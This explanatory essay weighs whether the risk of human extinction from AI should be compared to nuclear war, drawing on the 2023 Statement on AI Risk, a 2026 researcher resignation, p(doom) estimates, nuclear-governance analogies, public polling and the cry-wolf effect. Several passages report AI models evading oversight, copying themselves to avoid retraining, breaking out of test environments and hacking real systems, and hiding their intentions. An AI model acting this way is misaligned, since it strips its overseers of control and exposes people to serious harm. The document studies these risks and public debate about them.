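# Whether to compare the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war

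## The warning and the disagreement about it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause the death of all humans. Since 2023, some of the best-known researchers in the field, along with the heads of companies that build AI, have said publicly that they take this possibility seriously. Many of them have made a nuclear comparison, meaning any public statement that puts the danger from AI beside that of nuclear weapons or nuclear war. Other researchers and journalists think such warnings are harmful or wrong. Their dispute overlaps with the one about how dangerous AI is, but the two are distinct, because it is possible to believe in the danger and still think a particular warning was badly made, or to reject all talk of extinction and still want governments to restrain the companies.

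Axios' guide for general readers, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), sorts the feared routes to catastrophe into misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people use a very capable system as a weapon, for instance to help them make a deadly virus. Loss of control means the system pursues goals its makers never intended, evades their oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down. Fears about loss of control centre on superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself faster than its makers can follow. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

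Even very worried researchers leave open how AI would cause human extinction. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila put the question to David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who campaigns for international limits on AI. "We do not actually know," Krueger began. He then described a world in which AI runs the factories, the weapons and the distribution of resources, so that it controls every existing technology capable of killing people.

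Insiders use the term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Axios listed 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, called any figure a wild guess and said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

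The numbers also measure different things. Some people count only literal extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a lasting loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award with LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but that could fall well short of extinction. Hinton has said that anybody who offers such a probability is just reporting a gut feeling. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no.

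### The Statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. The statement's signers said that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...".

In March 2023 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause development of the largest AI models for six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Musk, but few people at the leading laboratories did. Krueger then proposed a much shorter statement (CNN, 2023), and the Center for AI Safety took it up. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he wanted a short statement to unite experts who shared a general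 worry but disagreed about the specific risks and what to do about them. He said a menu of thirty proposed interventions "dilutes the message". The Center showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, who had left Google in May to speak more freely. The statement then reached the big laboratories, where employees began to sign.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, and the chief executives of three of the leading AI companies at the time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Some signers had first-hand experience with nuclear weapons policy. Angela Kane had been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore ran a centre on strategic weapons.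 The Center for AI Safety listed signers from more than two dozen countries, among them China, Russia, India and Pakistan, all of which have nuclear weapons. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders.

The statement these people signed is narrower than many later accounts of it. They ranked a priority without giving a probability, date or mechanism, or asking for any particular law. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%. The looser reading began with the organisers on the first day, when the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) placed the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk rather than its priority.

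The Center said the sentence was meant to make it easier to raise the most severe risks in public and to create common knowledge, in which each expert knows that many others are worried and knows that they know it too. Hendrycks spoke of a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The Statement was partly a message from experts to one another, and it worked as one. Hendrycks also denied that it pushed other problems aside. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms, meaning those AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias and disinformation. Krueger later told Mattila that he had hoped for more of a reaction from governments than the Statement got.

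### The posts of September 2026

Further warnings followed, mostly from people leaving AI companies, and each reached a limited audience. Lichtenberg (2026) collected the figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, and his post drew about 1 million. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

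On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making an AI model. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes his central claims. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." That last sentence implies that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, though it does not mention them. By the next day the post had over 110 million views.

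Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was talking about future systems, and PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he called the risk from present models "low", but this qualification was repeated much less widely than the number. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority.

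Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" might suggest a stronger accusation than he made. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but that he worried about the future. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also called the word "doom" "kind of silly".

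Several things may explain why this warning spread when earlier ones, some from far more eminent people, had not. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger's reply made it much more explosive. Earlier events had also prepared the public. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recalled that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Lichtenberg points out that most Americans had come to oppose AI data centres by the spring. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often. Nobody can say from a single case how much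 each of these contributed, but because a cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

### Why the numbers shocked people

Hubinger's colleagues were already familiar with estimates like his. Hinton's and Musk's had been public for years, and Amodei's for a year. That week, millions of people learned that such estimates were routine.

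Part of the shock arises because people inside and outside AI laboratories interpret the probability differently. Axios explained that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside compare the same number with risks they know, and almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company did not yet know how to make it safe. The computer scientist Cal Newport went further and interpreted the warning as a threat. In his reply, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that employees were claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction they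 probably could not keep from going off by accident, and had no interest in stopping.

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from a head of alignment science and take it for an ordinary expert estimate. An engineer's estimate of how often a valve fails is based on data from many valves. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one, so Hubinger's figure is based on his own judgement, however well informed.

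Insiders' habit of quoting p(doom) numbers also troubles people who think the danger is very great. Gold wants researchers to stop giving the numbers because the public takes them too seriously, while these critics want researchers to take them as seriously as the public did. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book calling for a halt to superintelligence, describes researchers "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties" as if the numbers were science fiction. It argues that even a p(doom) of 5% would justify shutting down the whole field immediately, and that people who quote such figures calmly have lost sight of what they mean.

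### Two errors and four positions

These complaints concern two possible mistakes, false alarms and under-reaction. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that does not arrive and would not have arrived without the warning. The second condition matters because a warning can prevent the danger it describes. If governments restrain AI and no catastrophe follows, that alone does not show that the people who warned were wrong. Under-reaction is doing too little about a real danger because the warning was absent, weak or disbelieved. If the danger is extinction, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

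Speakers who guard against one of these errors tend to risk the other. Careful, qualified language makes a false alarm less likely but is easier to ignore. Coxon accused senior people of softening their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. His critics think blunt warnings frighten people about something that will not happen.

A speaker also has to choose a framing, which is the aspect of a subject to emphasize, such as extinction, jobs or children. The same events can support more than one framing. Coxon treated the summer's break-ins by AI models as a sign of where the technology was heading. Newport took them as evidence about one narrow type of product, a program that runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He concluded that companies could stop building it tomorrow with almost no loss of revenue.

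The main positions on what to tell the public are these:

- Say it as starkly as nuclear war. Krueger, who thinks the end of humanity more likely than not on the present course, wants governments to approach superintelligence with the kind of caution they reserve for nuclear weapons.
- Say it, but concretely and with remedies. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, welcomed Coxon's willingness to speak but thought that a post naming no project to halt and no law to pass was more likely to produce anxiety than change, a complaint that Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* had already made about the warnings of 2023.
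- Talk about present harms. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, holds that AI is already doing damage and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.
- Do not say it, because it is untrue or self-serving. Newport does not believe that agents built on today's kind of language model can become superintelligent on their own, and other critics told Axios that the companies were hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them.

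## What the nuclear comparison claims and how people hear it

A person who puts AI beside nuclear war may be making any of four claims:

- Equal scale: AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war.
- Equal priority: governments should take AI as seriously as they take nuclear war.
- A similar kind of event: the catastrophe would be sudden and total.
- Similar remedies: treaties, inspection and deterrence, which states worked out for nuclear weapons, would also work for AI.

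A person can hold some of these claims without the others. For example, someone who expects humans to lose control to AI over several decades, through software that no inspector could find, accepts the claim of equal scale but rejects the claims about the event and the remedies. The 2023 Statement commits its signers only to a version of equal priority. Most speakers don't say which claim they mean, so the audience has to guess.

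The comparison is also very common in policy debate. Writers have likened AI to dozens of things, including fire, electricity and contact with aliens, but Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has "won out".

### Equal scale

Scale can mean the harm done if the catastrophe happens, or the expected harm, which is that harm multiplied by its probability. By the first measure, extinction is worse than almost any nuclear war, because most imaginable nuclear wars leave survivors. James Lewis, a security analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that a nuclear war with thousands of weapons a few decades ago would have killed hundreds of millions of people. People who warn of extinction from AI are talking about more than eight billion deaths, so the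 comparison can understate what they fear.

The dispute is therefore mostly about probability, and nobody has good numbers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Estimates of the chance of nuclear war also rest on judgement, since no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war.

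Lewis calls the warnings about AI nonsense. He thinks nuclear weapons are the only technology that could cause an existential catastrophe, and he treats AI as the latest in a series of mistaken panics, after overpopulation and peak oil. He argues that people believe these warnings because nuclear war really did threaten everyone, and decades of films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* taught audiences to expect the same of other technologies. That might well explain why the comparison comes to mind so easily, but it doesn't show that the warnings about AI are wrong.

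The list of failed panics is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody would be left to list a scare that ended in human extinction, so people would see only scares that didn't end that way, whether or not the danger was real. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, a fear about a new technology that he thinks was justified. One of his entries is also doubtful. He compares a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with 7 million deaths from covid-19, which is roughly the number of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

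Lewis does have a point about the evidence, though. Nuclear weapons haven't ended humanity either, but two destroyed cities and some two thousand test explosions show what one bomb can do, and analysts can use that to estimate the effects of a nuclear war. AI has caused no comparable disaster to start from. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists the absence of mass deaths from AI so far as one of the differences between the two technologies.

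With no such case to work from, sceptics ask for a mechanism. About a week after the Statement appeared, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he greatly respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He promised to talk to people who thought it could, and invited readers to suggest some.

Several people have since described possible paths, some of which involve nuclear war. A computer science professor quoted in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) suggested that AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, by hacking early warning systems". Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, think existing systems are already dangerous enough to start one. In a crisis, they argue, AI could flood leaders with information, speed up escalation and amplify the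 blind spots in human judgement. Ng had dismissed the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons by itself because no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing it, but in Slovic and Lin's scenario a human still gives the order, in a hurry and badly informed. Their argument supports the claim that AI could cause harm on the scale of nuclear war, but gives much less support to the claim that it could cause extinction. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, described pathways to human extinction.

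People who expect superintelligence often say that Ng asked for the wrong thing, because a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to name the moves. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, forecasts that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". The chess argument is sound if the AI is playing against us and can act in the world as freely as a player moves pieces, but a sceptic like Ng would want somebody to establish both of those assumptions. The claim of equal scale therefore has substance but is unproven, and a speaker who states it as a fact is going beyond the evidence.

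### Equal priority

Equal priority is easier to defend, because it does not require the two dangers to be equally large or equally likely. Priority depends on how much a given effort would reduce each danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion dollars would cut either the chance of nuclear war this decade from 2% to 1.9% or the chance of extinction from AI from 1% to 0.8%. The next billion should then go to reducing the risk from AI, even though AI is the less likely disaster. With different numbers, it could be better spent on preventing nuclear war.

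In 2023, two Australian academics argued, in effect, about how much priority the risk from AI should get. Tim Miller, who co-directed a centre for AI and digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the technology news site Information Age that putting AI on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics was "ridiculous". He said pandemics had happened and countries did have nuclear weapons, so those disasters could strike tomorrow. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who had signed the Statement, replied that the biggest difference was that AI was "completely unregulated". He asked whether anyone could imagine letting private companies develop nuclear weapons for profit with no government oversight. Miller ranked dangers by how soon they could arrive, and Goldstein by how little anyone was doing about them. Both considerations matter, and the same danger can be both distant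 and neglected.

Each of them relied on a premise that is now out of date. Miller considered a dangerous agent speculation because the most powerful AI anyone knew how to build "predicts word sequences". By March 2026, Kestin and Soares could cite AI good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected, and systems that act in the world on their own. In that summer's break-outs, models hacked into real computer systems, and hacking was the first dangerous capability on Goldstein's list for governments to monitor. The weakness of AI is no longer a good reason to put the subject off, although there is still no AI system ready to kill hundreds of millions of people within the hour, as nuclear arsenals are. Goldstein's premise is also out of date, since the European Union now has an AI Act.

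In a loose sense, the US government had accepted the claim before the Statement existed. In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks, and RAND (2024) delivered one that covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. The assessment treats AI as a danger that a government should study, but that doesn't mean AI or supervolcanoes deserve as much effort as nuclear war.

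### A sudden event or a slow one

Nuclear war makes people think of an attack that is over in an afternoon. Lewis puts the flight time of a long-range missile at less than 40 minutes. Most of the harm people expect from AI would not happen that quickly. Gibbons compares the chief executives of AI companies with the US president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She finds the parallel useful as a warning about giving one person so much power. But the president's order would kill people within the hour, whereas an executive who releases a model does damage later and indirectly, when other people use it maliciously.

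In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack made the fullest case against the image of sudden attack. They propose nuclear winter as a better match. Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, crops fail, and famine spreads to countries that were never bombed. The damage passes from one system to the next in ways that are hard to predict. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack see AI as a similar disruption to global systems and think it has already begun, with disinformation spreading distrust, social media algorithms increasing polarisation, and synthetic media weakening people's shared sense of reality.

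They also warn that people who equate AI with nuclear attack, as the cruder comparison does, risk bringing back the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. Their reasoning is presumably that if the only possible outcomes are total safety and total destruction, no lead over a rival is large enough and partial measures look pointless. A government that thinks this way about AI will want to reach superintelligence first, whatever the risk.

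This argument challenges the suddenness of the event more strongly than its size. A comparison to nuclear winter is hardly reassuring, since famine could kill far more people than the explosions. The two images also suit different dangers. Nuclear winter describes the slow erosion of institutions quite well, but it fits badly with the fear that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could no longer be stopped, in which case the end might come very quickly. Nobody knows which of these dangers to prepare for, and a speaker who says only "like nuclear war" implicitly chooses one.

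### Similar remedies

Klyman and Piliero acknowledge one useful similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips, so governments can control a physical input to each. In 2024 the United States and China held more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

Beyond that, Klyman and Piliero find mostly differences. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, so inspectors can distinguish peaceful use from weapons work. Peaceful and dangerous uses of AI can't be separated this way, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, but anyone can copy a model once a company has released it openly. Governments built the first bombs, whereas in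 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. Klyman and Piliero conclude that copying nuclear controls will fail. They would rather borrow from agreements on cyberattacks, outer space and naval incidents, which limit what states do with a technology instead of who has it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further and calls basing AI policy on the analogy "conceptually flawed".

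Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, disagrees with this kind of dismissal. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She sorted them into four problem areas:

- The early years of a transformative technology. These authors study the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists saw the bomb coming and tried to control it. Many of their lessons are discouraging. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, for instance, so the philosopher Toby Ord advises against any plan that relies on one team keeping its lead secret while it works on safety.
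- Security and strategy. Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from a dash for superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Another group modelled technology races and found that investment in safety can raise the total risk, if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
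- International institutions and agreements. Many authors discuss an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and most of them stress its limits. Because software is so hard to inspect, several propose tracking chips instead.
- Safety regulation within one country. One proposal would make developers show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance, as modern nuclear safety regulation does. Hatz finds this group of authors quite optimistic.

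The works she reviewed repeatedly cite the same differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is intangible software, it is developing at unprecedented speed, and private companies lead the work. Outsiders struggle to monitor it or verify what anyone has built. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts all of these and still thinks the analogy is worth having, because scholars use it for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. It gives them a developed vocabulary for deterrence, stability and arms control, which also helps them say precisely where AI differs from the nuclear case. They learn from failures, and the differences help here, because discovering that IAEA-style inspection would not work on software is itself a lesson. They also use the analogy to make bold proposals respectable. Governments in the 1940s seriously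 discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, so scholars can at least propose an international monopoly on AI chips.

This is a good defence of the analogy as a research tool, but a weaker one of using the comparison in a speech. Hatz included only works that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain and make recommendations about AI, so writers who thought the exercise pointless had little chance of being included. Specialists also wrote her 43 works and had the space to list every difference, whereas a member of the public hears little beyond the words "nuclear war".

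People who make the comparison can't easily control what listeners conclude from it. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a congressional advisory body on US-China relations recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race towards advanced AI, and that the following year the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Krueger compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons because he wants governments to hold back, but other people hear the comparison and decide that their own country should build it first, which is close to what Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack feared.

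Domestic remedies hold up best. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons, and should come before international frameworks. This fits Hatz's finding that those writing about domestic regulation were the optimistic ones.

### Why advocates make the comparison anyway

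Campaigners compare AI to nuclear war partly because "AI risk" is vague, and many people will assume it means losing their jobs. The comparison prevents that misunderstanding. Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, objects to reflexively likening AI to the Industrial Revolution or electrification and wants people to consider it alongside nuclear weapons, as a technology with similar systemic risks and a similar need for coordination. The choice of comparison affects what people worry about. People thinking of the Industrial Revolution will ask about wages and retraining, and they may reasonably expect things to turn out well eventually.

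Some groups are also blunt on purpose. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers in several countries, opens its website with the line "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", directly above a call to ban the development of superintelligence. That line, like the headline of the Center for AI Safety's own press release, is looser than the Statement. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes informing lawmakers "without mincing words" and counts more than 110 British lawmakers in the group's coalition. This support is some evidence that blunt talk need not put politicians off. But lawmakers also heard the rest of the briefing and received thousands of messages from constituents, so nobody can tell what the comparison itself added.

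The pairing of that headline with a ban shows another reason for the comparison. A law against an entire line of research sounds extreme in most industries, but less so once people have accepted that the product belongs with nuclear weapons, which states already restrict. Hatz describes the same effect among scholars. It may also reach across party lines, since Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, argues for applying nuclear lessons to AI on the conservative site Townhall. Hatz's historical examples cannot show whether a comparison that widens the range of policies under discussion also wins votes for any of them.

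### What listeners made of the Statement

Most Americans agreed with the Statement when a pollster showed it to them a few days after its release. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 US adults online on 2 and 3 June 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that 59% agreed with the Statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral.

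People could agree with the Statement without worrying much about AI day to day. In the same survey, 68% said they worried at most "a little bit" in daily life about the negative effects of AI, compared with 71% in April, before the Statement. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no change. So the Statement did not cause widespread alarm in its first days, though many respondents had probably not heard of it before the survey. Elsey and Moss also warned that people who agree with the Statement may not support specific policies, and that people who reject it may still support some.

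Kestin and Soares collected results from other surveys that used the same sentence. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it. In 2024, around 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Kestin and Soares also surveyed people attending a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, agreement rose from 93% to 96%. These groups differ in many ways, including their prior interest in the subject, and all of them read the version that mentions nuclear war.

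Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons into themes, and a single comment could count under several. The right-hand column below shows the results as approximate shares of everyone in the survey.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of all respondents |
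|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

Many of the people who named other priorities objected to the comparison directly. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". The researchers could not tell how people had understood the sentence. Some may have thought it meant that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, some that AI belongs in the same general class, and some only that AI should be one of several risks that governments work on. The objections make most sense as replies to the first reading, which is a stronger claim than the one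 the experts signed. In another report, Rethink Priorities found that the British public was substantially less concerned about AI risk than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

These answers do not show that the comparison backfired. A person who says AI is less serious than nuclear war has rejected a ranking, but may still be very worried about AI. They may even be more worried than before, if the mention of nuclear war made them judge AI against a much higher standard than they otherwise would have. Rethink Priorities raised the possibility of a backlash but said its data could not establish one. It also analysed only the comments of people who disagreed, so the count leaves out anyone the comparison persuaded. Many of the objectors brought up climate change, which the Statement does not mention, and they might well have done so whatever it had compared AI to.

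The answers are also more than three years old. One respondent could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to reliably transcribe a text message, and another said AI was "just taking information and rewriting it". People who disagreed in 2023 because they thought AI was too weak might answer differently after the break-ins of 2026.

### The experiment that would settle it

To learn how the nuclear comparison affects people's concern about AI, a researcher would have to randomly assign them to read the same message with or without it. One group would read that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A second would read the same sentence ending with "alongside nuclear war", and a third would read it ending with "alongside pandemics". With the third group, the researcher could check whether any effect is specific to nuclear war or comes from having a comparison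 at all.

The researcher should compare the groups on identical questions, such as how worried people are, how likely they think extinction is, where AI ranks among the country's problems, whether they support a particular law and whether they trust the speaker. Agreement with the sentence is not a reliable comparison, since each group would be judging a different one. Repeating the questions some weeks later would show whether any difference lasts. If about half of people support the law, a study needs nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The first Rethink Priorities survey had 2,407 people, which would be too few even for two groups.

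The wording of a question can greatly affect people's answers, which is another reason to run the test. When Rethink Priorities offered people verbal categories in an earlier survey, 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". When it asked for a percentage in June 2023, half of people gave 15% or more.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest is probably *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which researchers surveyed people before and after they read a packet of articles. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", covered severe, large-scale risks to society and was included to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all. It differed from the other packets in far more than a comparison with nuclear war. Much of the wider debate is also about a different choice. For example, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*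 (2025) argues that direct talk of extinction will not build the civil society movement that AI safety needs, which is a reason to change the subject of the message rather than just remove the comparison with nuclear war. Tests of messages about AI and weapons do not fill the gap either, because warning that AI will be used in weapons is different from claiming that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

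## Crying wolf: what a false alarm costs and when a warning is still worth giving

People who hear that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war may pay less attention to the next warning if companies then release new models for several years without a catastrophe. Psychologists call this weaker response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Shlomo Breznitz of the University of Haifa brought the idea into psychology in the 1980s. He threatened people in a laboratory with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks, and found that every false alarm made the warnings less credible.

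Some critics who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf say that people have always feared new technology, and others say that the advocates' earlier alarms about AI came to nothing. Both charges came up in a panel discussion at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, said that everything from trains to electricity had been "considered the end of the world at some point". The moderator, the journalist Kevin Roose, saw "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because new systems kept coming out without the world ending.

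### Trains, electricity and black holes

Victorians did fear trains, and doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting injured the brain and caused fits of madness. New Yorkers of the 1880s had good reason to fear the electric wires over their streets, which killed several people. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on what was supposed to be a low-voltage line, and his body hung smouldering in the wires for most of an hour. But these were fears of local harm, and no doctor or engineer of any standing seems to have argued that trains or electricity would kill everyone, so Guo's "end of the world" works only as a figure of speech.

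The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a better match because some people thought it might destroy the Earth. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, arguing that it could create a black hole. Physicists examined the idea and explained publicly why the machine was safe. With AI, a large share of the specialists are themselves worried, and there is no comparable reassurance. Past technology scares are therefore a reason to discount alarm among laypeople, but a much weaker reason to discount a danger that many specialists believe is real.

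### What AI safety advocates actually predicted

The second charge is easier to check, because the warnings are recent and on record.

The example critics cite most often is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and, they say, called too dangerous to release. OpenAI held back the full version at first because it worried about disinformation and other misuse, but nobody there suggested that GPT-2 might kill people. It released the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 was therefore at most a false alarm about a modest harm, and the precaution only delayed the full release by nine months.

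It is too early to treat the warnings of 2023 as failed prophecies, as critics do. The laboratories did not pause as the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked, and no disaster followed, but neither the letter nor the Statement on AI Risk gave a date for a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *Time* that year that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. Nobody has yet built superhuman AI, so his prediction has not been tested. Hinton expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043.

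This defence is sound, because asking for a precaution is different from predicting what will happen without it. But demanding an emergency pause implies that there is an emergency. Readers who remember the demand but not its wording will feel that the danger never came, and the cry-wolf effect depends on what the audience remembers.

Some alarms deserve the criticism more than others. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said that models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted developers to stop work on any they could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above the lower limit, for anyone to download. This was a proposed rule and not a forecast, but the lower limit was far too low.

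Exaggeration on social media is another problem. In late 2024 researchers reported an experiment in which an AI model, told that it would be retrained to behave worse, sometimes tried to copy itself out of the developer's control. A popular account posted the result as a sign that everyone might soon be dead. One of the researchers complained that the post implied they had caught the model escaping in the real world. Defenders of the account answered that it had quoted him almost word for word and had left out only that he had set the situation up, but that was the detail readers most needed to judge the danger.

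That winter, one advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and no reply gave a clear example. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic, so the search was not thorough. But critics who accuse the movement of crying wolf rarely cite such a prediction either. The movement's record so far consists mostly of overcautious proposals and some overheated posts.

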